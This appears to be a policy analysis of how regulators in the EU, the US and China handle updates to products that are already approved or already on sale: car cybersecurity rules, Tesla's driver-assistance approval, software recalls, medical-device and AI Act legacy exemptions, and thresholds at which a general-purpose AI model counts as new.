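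Press reports linked nine models to the rule. S&P Global Mobility, an industry forecaster, checked them in July 2024 and attributed five to the rule: the Macan, Boxster and Cayman from Porsche, and the R8 and TT from Audi. The Up is not among the five, despite Schäfer's explanation, so the count depends on whether it includes cars that were near the end of their lives anyway. The same doubt applies to the Transporter, since Volkswagen already had a successor on the way.

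The best evidence that the rule mattered is that Porsche kept selling some of these cars elsewhere. Hogg reports that petrol versions would remain available in places such as North America. If buyers had lost interest or the factory had become uneconomic, sales would have ended there too.

The barrier was mostly re-engineering. For designs approved before July 2024, Regulation 155 allowed a maker that could not have developed the model under a certified system to show instead that it had adequately considered cybersecurity. The maker could also substitute other protections where the listed ones were not feasible. Given these allowances, the paperwork alone is unlikely to have stopped a company the size of Volkswagen.

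S&P Global Mobility estimated that the cost of bringing an existing model into line could "easily exceed $1 million", even for a small car with few features. A cost of $1 million would not explain the withdrawals. Spread over 10,000 cars, it is $100 each, which Porsche could have added to the price of a Macan without losing many buyers. For the models that makers dropped, either the cost must have been far higher, as Schäfer's remark about a new architecture implies, or the work could not have been finished in time. S&P Global Mobility thought withdrawal made sense for models that sold in small numbers or were close to retirement, and expected makers to pay for upgrades to high-volume models with several years left.

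Governments accepted that the rule would lead to old designs being replaced. They applied it first to new types and later to all new cars, which gave makers two years to upgrade old designs or stop selling them. The American exemption for coal plants, by contrast, had no end date. But the rule did not require makers to rebuild cars already on the road. An Up bought in June 2024 still has the same electronics, though buyers who wanted a new one a month later had to choose another car. Porsche had no successor to the Boxster and Cayman ready, and its new Macan was electric only. Nobody appears to have measured whether the withdrawals prevented any attacks.

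### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is an example of how European authorities handle a product that changes often. The software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026. The approval was for version 2026.3.6 and is provisional and valid for at least 36 months, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026).

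Existing rules did not fully allow the system. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance allows hands-off driving only on motorways. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a member state approve new technology that does not fit the rules if it is at least as safe as they require. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that Tesla also needed exemptions because the law was written for separate functions working side by side, whereas FSD is a single system trained to perform all of them.

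As with medical AI software, retraining a driver assistance system to improve one function can alter the others, so almost every retrained version will affect something the authority approved.

RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. It reports over 3,000 hours of its own testing on tracks and public roads, as well as data from 1.8 million kilometres that Tesla's test cars had driven in Europe. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The bill was much smaller than the income Tesla missed during those 18 months, since about 3,700 subscribers paying the Dutch price of €99 a month would cover it in one month.

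### How later versions are cleared

Tesla must check any significant update to its self-driving software with the Dutch regulator, RDW, before releasing it, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). The first well-documented case of such an update came in the autumn. The approved software let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and France, Germany, Sweden and others objected. Tesla asked RDW to approve a limit of 10%. The new setting also returns to zero each time the car starts.

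RDW approved the changes on 3 November. According to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026), it found that they would not impair the way the car drives and that the existing approval still applied, so it did not need to amend the approval documents. That was the least demanding outcome possible for an update to an approved function. RDW then notified nine other countries that had accepted the Dutch approval. Tesla had already offered to rename the system when Germany's transport minister came out in favour of approval in early October, so the review probably took weeks.

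The change was easy because it only restricted what the software could already do. It still involved a trade-off, since Tesla had told Traficom that drivers needed the larger margin where the car misreads the speed limit and would otherwise travel too slowly. A new driving model would be much harder to get approved. On 9 April, the day before the Dutch approval, Elon Musk announced a version 15 with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the previous version. RDW could hardly treat such a system as the one it had tested.

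Traficom decided that cars already on the road normally need no inspection after receiving the approved system, because RDW had already assessed the same type of car with the software installed.

### How far Europe trails the United States

Tesla opened FSD to every buyer in North America in November 2022, about three years and five months before Dutch drivers got it. Version numbers are a poor guide to the remaining gap because the Dutch number, 2026.3.6, refers to the car's whole software package, while Tesla numbers its American driving software separately (a car in California was running 14.2.2.3 in January 2026). RDW also says the two versions are not comparable, since Europe has different rules and the cars there run different software.

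RDW's testing accounts for about 18 of the 41 months of delay. For much of the rest, European rules had no category for a system of this kind. In April, Tesla expected Germany, France and Italy to accept the Dutch decision within four to eight weeks. Italy did so only in the autumn, and Germany and France had not by early December.

### What the Dutch authority reports on safety

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". RDW had also moved Tesla from yearly to monthly reporting. By 1 December it still had no incident that required it to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026), but it gave no figures for how far drivers had travelled with the system on or how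 often they had to take over.

This is reassuring about gross faults but is weak evidence about fatal crashes. Dutch traffic causes roughly one death for every 200 million kilometres driven. At that rate, one would expect about 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres, so a record with no deaths is likely whether the system is somewhat safer than a human driver or several times more dangerous.

The authority's own claim also became weaker. In April RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe as" them. Between those dates, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, asked for the evidence in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). The council cited American research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents more crashes than automatic emergency braking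 and lane-keeping do. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely too much on the system after weeks or months of use.

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW replied that it had not relied on Tesla's figures alone. It said it had compared recent Teslas without FSD with test cars using FSD in Europe, and that its own experts had checked the statistics. This comparison is better evidence than a company's published averages, but people driving test cars probably pay closer attention than ordinary commuters.

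### The EU vote

Tesla's driver-assistance system is legal in the Netherlands and eleven other EU member states, most of them small. Approval for the whole EU requires the agreement of a committee of national governments, with at least 15 states representing 65% of the population in favour. The committee did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission has moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December 2026, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

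Approval looks more likely than it did in the summer. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, formerly one of the main critics, said on 4 December that it would vote in favour. By then Tesla had tightened driver monitoring, cut the speed margin and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. But according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a Commission letter said that all parties still thought technical changes were necessary before an EU-wide release. If the governments vote no, the national approvals lapse after six months. If they vote yes, the Commission must adapt the general rules, which Traficom expects to take about two years, and other makers can then use the same technology.

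The vote gives governments leverage that they would not have over a finished approval. Tesla made these changes while it still needed their support, so here review before sale produced safety fixes. It is less clear whether governments could win similar changes after an EU-wide approval.

### The United States: self-certification and recalls by software

American law does not require cars to be approved before sale. Makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. Tesla can therefore release a new version of its driving software without prior approval (Electrek, 2026). If a maker finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. This counts as a recall even if the repair is a software download.

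This system can be very fast. In October 2021 Tesla sent a new version of FSD to customers who were testing it, and some of the cars began to brake for no reason. Tesla withdrew the version within about a day and then filed a recall covering 11,704 cars. A European authority might have caught the fault before release, but requiring prior approval might also have delayed the repair.

Downloads also reach more cars than dealer repairs. In an ordinary recall, owners have to visit a dealer, and about a third of the cars typically never get the repair. Almost every connected car receives a repair sent by download.

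Sending software quickly does not help if the maker and the regulator disagree about whether there is a fault. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's older Autopilot system in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and used a remote update to add more warnings for inattentive drivers. The following April, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the fix worked, because updated cars were still crashing. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A review before release might have revealed that weakness, but it would not have shortened the 28 months between the first investigation and the recall.

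The recall label can also discourage carmakers from disclosing defects. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot recognise emergency lights, and NHTSA wrote to ask why it had not filed a recall. A carmaker that quietly fixes a defect avoids headlines about a recall of two million cars, but leaves the regulator and the public with no record of the fault.

### China's rules on remote updates

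China has moved from light supervision of updates towards approval. In February 2025 its industry ministry and its market regulator told carmakers to report remote updates to the authorities before sending them. If an update changes a car's main technical parameters, the maker must first get its product approval amended. An update that adds automated driving, in which the car is responsible for watching the road, needs the industry ministry's permission. A maker may not use a remote update to hide a defect and must file a recall if the update corrects one.

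Officials took a harder line after a crash in March 2025 killed three students in a Xiaomi SU7, which had been using driver assistance on a motorway shortly before it hit a barrier. In April the ministry called in carmakers and, according to press accounts of the meeting, told them to stop testing unfinished driving features on customers and to update their cars less often. The instruction to update less often is unusual, since most regulators who slow updates do so as a side effect. The argument for it is that frequent releases had let carmakers sell software before they finished testing it.

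China also adopted a compulsory standard on software updates that resembles Regulation 156. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to existing ones from January 2028, so older designs again have two years to comply.

In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 cars because their driver assistance could fail to recognise or warn of hazards in unusual conditions. It repaired them by remote update. The recall came almost six months after the crash and, as with Autopilot, most of the delay seems to have come from establishing the fault. Tesla waited much longer for permission to offer its full driving software in China, and began sending it to some cars there only on 4 December 2026.

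### Did the rules change how fast makers fix faults?

There is no good evidence that any of these rules has changed how often, or how quickly, carmakers issue safety fixes. Remote recalls were common before China tightened its rules. In 2024 they covered about 4 million of the roughly 11 million cars recalled there, and Tesla made most of those 4 million. A rise in these counts could come from a rule or from the spread of connected cars. A maker that labels more of its updates as recalls will also seem to fix more faults, even if it sends the same software.

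A better test would follow the same fault in the same model on several continents. Tesla, for example, sells nearly identical cars in California, Amsterdam and Shanghai, and a researcher could record when owners in each place receive a given fix. The software differs between regions, so a fault in one version may not exist in another. The test would therefore work best for problems unrelated to driver assistance, such as a faulty warning light, where the versions are most alike.

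## Old products exempt until changed: EU rules for medical devices and high-risk AI

When the EU tightened its cybersecurity rules for cars, makers had two years to upgrade their old designs or stop selling them. Makers of medical devices got longer to meet a new EU law, but only for devices whose design and purpose stayed largely unchanged. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts existing AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring while their design stays largely unchanged, and for most of those systems the exemption has no end date.

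### Medical devices on old certificates

A firm needs a certificate from a notified body to sell all but the simplest medical devices in the EU. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national government has designated to check products against EU law. The check is a form of conformity assessment, in which a firm shows before sale that its product meets the legal requirements.

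The Medical Device Regulation replaced two older directives on 26 May 2021 and requires more clinical evidence. Article 120 lets firms keep selling devices certified under the directives. Lawmakers meant this to end in May 2024, but notified bodies could not certify devices fast enough, and Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* attributes the later extension to that bottleneck. Devices in the highest risk class and many implants can now stay on sale until 31 December 2027, and most others until 31 December 2028.

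This legacy exemption applies only if the device still complies with the old directive. The firm must also have applied by May 2024 for a certificate under the new regulation, either for the old device or for one meant to replace it. It must not have made any "significant change in the design or intended purpose" since 26 May 2021. The new regulation's rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting incidents apply to old devices too.

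MDCG's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) is the main guide to which changes are significant. A group representing all the member states endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. The table gives examples, and those on software follow OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* (2026), a summary by a seller of compliance tools.

| Change to an old device | Does it keep its exemption? |
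|---|---|
| New factory, or new supplier working to the same specifications | Yes |
| Fewer approved uses or patient groups | Yes |
| New use, patient group or part of the body | No |
| Stent length between two lengths already certified | Yes |
| New operating principle | No |
| Bug fix or security update that does not harm safety or performance | Yes |
| Algorithm change that may alter diagnosis or therapy | No |
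| Corrective action that a national authority has accepted | Yes |

A firm that wants to make a significant change to a device certified under the old directives must get the whole device certified under the new regulation before it can sell the changed version. It cannot pay for a review of the change alone, because notified bodies may no longer issue or amend certificates under the old directives. They can only confirm in writing that a proposed change is not significant, and the firm keeps that letter with its certificate. Review therefore costs much more when a change is significant.

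The rule is less strict for safety fixes. MDCG advises that a change is not significant if it belongs to a corrective action that the national authority has assessed and accepted. Corrective action is defined broadly, as one that removes the cause of an actual or potential fault or other "undesirable situation". Even if the authority accepts the change, the firm must still submit it to its notified body. The American rules for moderate-risk devices tend to be less lenient toward safety fixes.

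The exception also doesn't cover improvements that don't correct a problem. Suppose a monitor works as its maker promised, and the maker wants to add an alarm for a danger the device was never meant to detect. Changes to alarms are not on the guidance's list of harmless design changes, and the new alarm may be hard to present as a correction. The maker can save it for the replacement device it is already having certified, but if certification takes three years, patients will wait that long for the alarm.

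The European Commission's evaluation of the regulation found shortages of devices, especially niche and innovative ones, according to Simmons & Simmons. It also found that some devices reached the market very late and that firms withdrew others completely. But a firm may withdraw a device because a new certificate costs more than the device earns, whether or not Article 120 restricts changes. The findings are therefore weak evidence that the change trigger made firms freeze their products. Cancelled improvements are also much harder to see than withdrawals because they don't cause shortages.

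In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Baker McKenzie expects lighter rules for changes to certified devices, perhaps after a delay, in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The proposal would also let some old devices for rare conditions stay on sale past the current deadlines if their makers do not change them significantly, according to Technology Industries of Finland's *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations*. That would keep useful products available, since few firms would pay to recertify a device that sells in tiny numbers, but it would also give makers a lasting reason, rather than a temporary one, to leave those devices unchanged. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in March 2026, when the briefing *Medical devices* (2026) was published.

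### The AI Act's exemption

The AI Act's heaviest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. These are systems with one of the listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and systems that are safety components of certain regulated products. The provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. The provider must then put the system through a conformity assessment.

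For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a notified body. It still has to pay to meet the requirements and to document that it has done so. The first time a firm does this for a system, the bill is large, as it was for the owner of an old coal plant who had to buy a scrubber after triggering New Source Review.

These requirements do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation has been in force since 27 July.

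| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed purposes, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their designs later change significantly. The exemption has no end date for systems sold only to private customers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of manipulation, also apply to old systems.

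The Omnibus also clarified what "already on the market" means. If the provider lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can sell more units of the same type and model afterwards "without any additional obligations" as long as the design stays unchanged. A firm could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and offer the same design to new customers for years. The postponement gives firms 16 more months to bring hiring systems and similar systems under the exemption.

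The AI exemption is also looser than the one for medical devices. Makers of old devices must follow the new rules on monitoring and incident reports. But as Article 111(2) is worded, the Act as a whole does not apply to an old high-risk system until its design changes, so its provider would have no duty under the Act to monitor it. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

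The same regulation contains a different kind of exemption from its rule that providers must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video as artificial. Systems on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, even if they were updated in the meantime. This spared providers of old systems a sudden cost without giving them a reason to leave those systems unchanged.

### Which changes end the exemption

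The Act has a separate test for updating a system that has already passed an assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception works like a change control plan for an American medical device.

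Old systems lose their exemption through "significant changes in their designs", which is worded differently from the "substantial modification" test in Article 3(23). According to the explanatory text of the original Act, the two tests are equivalent in substance. But Article 3(23) compares a change with the initial assessment, which an exempt system never had. Its provider therefore has no approved plan that could cover a later update, and no finding of compliance that a change could affect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the same gap for chatbots built on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It explains that nobody assessed these chatbots for a particular purpose, so there is nothing to compare a change with.

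The test is especially hard to apply to a safety fix. CERRE gives retraining that changes a system's accuracy for different groups of people as an example of a change that affects compliance, and correcting a bias changes accuracy in this way. Read literally, "affects" covers improvements as well as harm, so a successful bias fix would be a substantial modification.

The Act can also be read more leniently. It borrowed the idea of a substantial modification from general EU product law, and the test in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on that law, is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. On this reading, a bias fix that lowers the risk and creates no new one would not count as a substantial modification. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026, so a vendor planning its 2028 budget cannot know which reading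 will apply.

Under Article 25, a customer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's obligations, including paying for the assessment. So does a firm that gives a general system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The original provider is then no longer responsible for the modified system. It must still help the new provider with documents, technical access and information about known faults, unless it clearly stated that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Since the Omnibus, the original provider can be fined for failing to cooperate.

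CERRE considers a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications, then reconfigures it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a tool that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less clear whether the retailer would become the provider if it only retrained the system on the past twelve months of applications, or lowered the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page.

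### One CV-screening system before and after the deadline

Suppose a vendor starts selling a CV-screening system to private companies early in 2027, and later finds that it ranks women below equally qualified men. The vendor can leave the fault, fix it or replace the system. In this invented example, leaving the fault costs 5 in lost customers and legal claims, fixing it costs 2 in engineering, and replacing the system costs 7 (4 to build the successor and 3 to move customers over). Bringing any system into line with the AI Act for the first time costs 10.

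| Situation | Fix | Successor | Leave | Cheapest for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Fix |
| Afterwards, if the fix is a significant change | 12 | 17 | 5 | Leave |
| The same, with a successor already on the way | 12 | 3 | 5 | Successor |
| Afterwards, if the fix is not a significant change | 2 | 17 | 5 | Fix |

The exemption doesn't discourage fixes before the deadline, because only changes made from that date onwards can end it. A vendor that finds the fault in November 2027 pays 2 to correct it, while one that finds it in January 2028 may pay 12. Vendors therefore have a good reason to look for faults in 2027 and less reason to look afterwards.

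After the deadline, leaving the fault is cheapest if the fix ends the exemption. The successor is cheaper than the fix only in the third row, where the vendor would have built a compliant one anyway, for example to add new functions. The vendor's only further expense is then moving customers over, though any who don't move keep the biased version. Some of the compliance work on the successor might also serve the old system, but even if that cut the old system's compliance cost from 10 to 4, the fix would cost 6, twice the price of moving the customers.

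If no successor is on the way, the vendor fixes the old system when leaving the fault would cost more than 12, perhaps because a court has awarded damages to rejected applicants. Discrimination law can therefore supply some of the incentive to fix faults that the AI Act's exemption removes, although an applicant who never learns why she was rejected is unlikely to sue.

A customer could try to correct the bias without the vendor. If its correction is a substantial modification, the customer becomes the provider and has to pay the bill of 10. A retailer with one copy of the system has far less revenue than the vendor to cover that bill, so it will probably wait for the vendor or stop using the system.

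Now suppose the fault is minor and the vendor wants to replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. The swap costs 4 in engineering and would earn 6 through better accuracy. Before the deadline, the vendor makes the swap. After it, a swap that noticeably changes accuracy would very likely count as a significant change, so it costs 14 and the vendor keeps the older model.

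The vendor may not be able to keep the older model for long, because its supplier can withdraw it. The vendor then has to swap models or close the product. If the product is worth 30 to the vendor, it pays the 14 to comply, and if the product is worth 12, it closes it. For vendors that rent a model, the exemption may therefore last only as long as the supplier keeps the old model running, even if they change nothing themselves.

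This prediction is based on the wording of the law. There is no evidence yet of how vendors respond, because the deadline is a year away. After that, researchers could compare hiring systems sold to private firms with similar ones sold to public authorities. The public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if they are never changed, so their vendors lose less by updating early. If vendors update the private firms' systems less often after December 2027, that would be fairly good evidence that the exemption discourages updates.

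### The case for the exemption

The main argument for exempting old systems is that their makers could not have known what to build. The Act presumes that firms comply if they follow official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A vendor that trained a system in 2024 may no longer have the data needed to document it. If every old system had to comply at once, some vendors would withdraw theirs, as Porsche and Audi withdrew cars, and customers would lose products that mostly worked.

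This is a good argument for giving old systems time, but a weak one for exempting them indefinitely. An end date would remove most of the reason to avoid fixes. Suppose the vendor in the example has to comply by the end of 2030 anyway. If a fix at the end of 2028 ends its exemption, it pays the 10 two years early, which at 5% interest costs it about 1. The fix then costs 3 in total, and the vendor makes it because leaving the fault costs 5. (A vendor that plans to retire the system before 2030 would still leave the fault alone.)

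Defenders of the rule can also point out that, as CERRE explains, the Blue Guide does not require a firm to repeat tests or rewrite documents for anything a modification leaves unaffected. If the CV-screening system had already passed an assessment, retesting it after the bias fix might cost 2. With 2 for engineering, the total would be 4, and the vendor would go ahead. If the vendor had planned for such corrections in the first assessment, it would pay only for the engineering. But an exempt system has no earlier tests to reuse, so its vendor must pay for a full assessment at the first significant change.

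Guidance could resolve this by not counting safety fixes as changes that end the exemption, as it does for old medical devices. CERRE recommends that the Commission publish criteria, a list of typical changes, and examples of changes that do and don't count. It suggests borrowing from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, where the test is whether a software update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Several of the think tank's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series, and technology companies gain from a narrow definition of such changes. The suggestion is still sensible, because a test for added risk would catch most dangerous updates and spare most repairs.

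CERRE's own proposed criteria would not quite let bias fixes pass, because one of them covers any change in behaviour that significantly affects bias, robustness or interpretability, whether for better or worse. The guidelines would need to distinguish improvements from deteriorations.

Regulators would also need to check vendors' fixes, because correcting one bias can create another. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hiring system shortlists 30% of qualified men, 20% of qualified women and 25% of qualified applicants over 50. After retraining, it shortlists 29% of the women but only 17% of the over-50s. A vendor that tested only for bias against women would report a success. For medical devices, a national authority has to accept a correction before it can be made without ending the device's exemption. The AI Act has no such step for hiring systems, so the vendor would decide alone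 whether its fix was harmless.

The Omnibus makes these problems easier to find by letting providers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The vendor of an exempt system can also use this permission, but the exemption doesn't require it to look for bias.

### Changes too small to review

Small updates can add up in hiring software, as they can in aircraft and medical AI. If the CV-screening vendor retrains its system every three months, and each retraining lowers the share of qualified older applicants on the shortlist by 1 percentage point, the share falls from 30% to 22% in two years, even though no single retraining looks significant.

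Article 111(2) does not specify which version the vendor should compare a change with. The obvious choice is the version on sale on 2 December 2027, since the exemption covers that one. But the Act does not require an exempt vendor to keep that version or record its changes, so an authority that became suspicious in 2030 might have nothing to compare the current version with. Makers of old medical devices face stricter rules. Their notified bodies check changes during regular inspections or before the firm makes them, and the numbered letters leave a record of how the device has changed since 2021. Requiring AI vendors to keep a copy of the exempt version and a log of changes would cost little.

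For systems that have passed an assessment, the risk comes from the exception for planned changes. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that describes many possible changes in that assessment can make more of them later without being assessed again. The changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but the hiring vendor draws up that risk assessment itself.

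Even an update that stays within its plan can cause harm elsewhere. CERRE imagines a hospital that links AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to sound an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and makes it more accurate for the elderly. Some patients might move from high-risk to low-risk, so the ward system would wait longer before calling a nurse. The ward system's vendor tested it with the old risk scores. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, and the Act does not make clear which of them, if either, should test the two systems together.

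## General-purpose and frontier AI models: when a release counts as new

The vendor of a CV-screening system may rent the general-purpose AI model inside it from a developer that releases a better version every few months. The EU, California and New York regulate developers of such models, and the US government has a voluntary review. None of these requires permission before a release. They call for tests, documents and reports, so the change trigger determines when a developer has to produce these again.

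### What the EU asks of a new model

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the rules normally cover a model if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

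The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to demand that the developer recall a model. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Further training by the same developer

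Developers first give these models general abilities through a large pre-training run on huge amounts of data, then use shorter rounds of training to specialise them or change how they behave. The Commission treats the start of the large pre-training run as the start of the model's life. Whatever the same developer does to the model after that, before or after release, does not make it a new model. A version that comes out two years later with much better abilities is therefore an update, unless it comes from another large pre-training run.

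The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed a stricter test. A developer's own later training could also create a "distinct model" if it used more than a third of the computing power that brings a model under the rules. For the systemic-risk duties, that meant about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses 8 × 10²⁴ to improve it. The draft would have required separate documents and a separate risk assessment, whereas under the final guidelines the developer updates the ones it has.

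Updating an existing model instead of releasing a new one only partly reduces a developer's duties. The developer avoids a second set of paperwork, but it must still examine what the extra training did, and it must keep its documents current and assess systemic risk for as long as the model exists. The AI Office, the Commission unit that drafted the test, also warned that the test's focus on the pre-training run was especially likely to change as the technology developed.

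Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases are new. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune" of an earlier model, although its name suggests an update to GPT-5. OpenAI makes the same statement in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On that account, each of the three is a successor with its own duties, and the GPT-5.2 summary also covers every later release in that model's life.

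### Changes by another firm

A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the firm does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

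This fallback can be much stricter. If a model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a firm that knows this can use up to 2 × 10²⁵ on its own changes, while one that doesn't must stay below about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a sixth as much. Few firms come near either limit, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The new provider only has to document its own modification if the model is an ordinary general-purpose one, but if the model has systemic risk, the provider takes on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission. A firm planning a large modification therefore has a reason to stay just below the limit.

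Computing power is also a poor measure of risk. Training a model to answer requests its developer taught it to refuse may take very little computing power, yet it could raise the risk more than a large project that improves the model's Finnish. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed that no modification by another firm significantly changed systemic risk at that time. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission can still apply the broader test of whether the risk has changed. But a firm that relies on the number alone may not realize that it has become a provider.

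### Extra time for models already on sale

Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this deadline, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed at the end of July.

Unlike the exemption for high-risk AI systems, this legacy exemption has an end date and does not depend on leaving the model unchanged. The Commission counts all later training by the same developer as part of an old model's life, so the model keeps its extra time to comply. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) presents this only as an argument that a developer could make. It adds that a new large pre-training run would end the benefit, and that another company that significantly changes the old model would probably have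 to comply at once for its own version.

Building on an old model can therefore postpone the duties. Suppose firm A had a model on sale in June 2025, trained it further, and released a greatly improved version in October 2026. Firm B released a model that month too, but pre-trained it from scratch. Even if the two models are equally capable, firm B has to comply on the day of release, while firm A has ten more months. Unlike the coal plant's owner, who kept an exemption by not modifying the plant, firm A can modify its model as much as it likes and stay exempt until then, as long as it doesn't pre-train a new one.

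This exemption probably has little effect on what developers build. Assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a pre-training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and the largest runs cost many times that. Reusing an old base saves a developer far more on computing than on paperwork, so developers would often do it without the exemption. The extra time also runs out for everyone in August 2027.

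No developer appears to have publicly claimed the extra time for a model it kept improving, and Clifford Chance names none. OpenAI has instead said that its recent models are new. The nearest suggestion of a benefit comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, but the benefit would be one fewer document to write, not a later deadline. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI published a training summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that one summary could in theory serve for both if Luna is the base model for Sol.

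Developers seem to have responded more to the start of fines than to the start of the duty to publish a training summary. A developer should publish this summary by the day it releases the model. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future complained that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models had all come out since August without a meaningful summary (*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in the EU on 11 December 2025, but the first version of its summary is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months later and three days before the Commission could impose fines.

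### Updating a safety report

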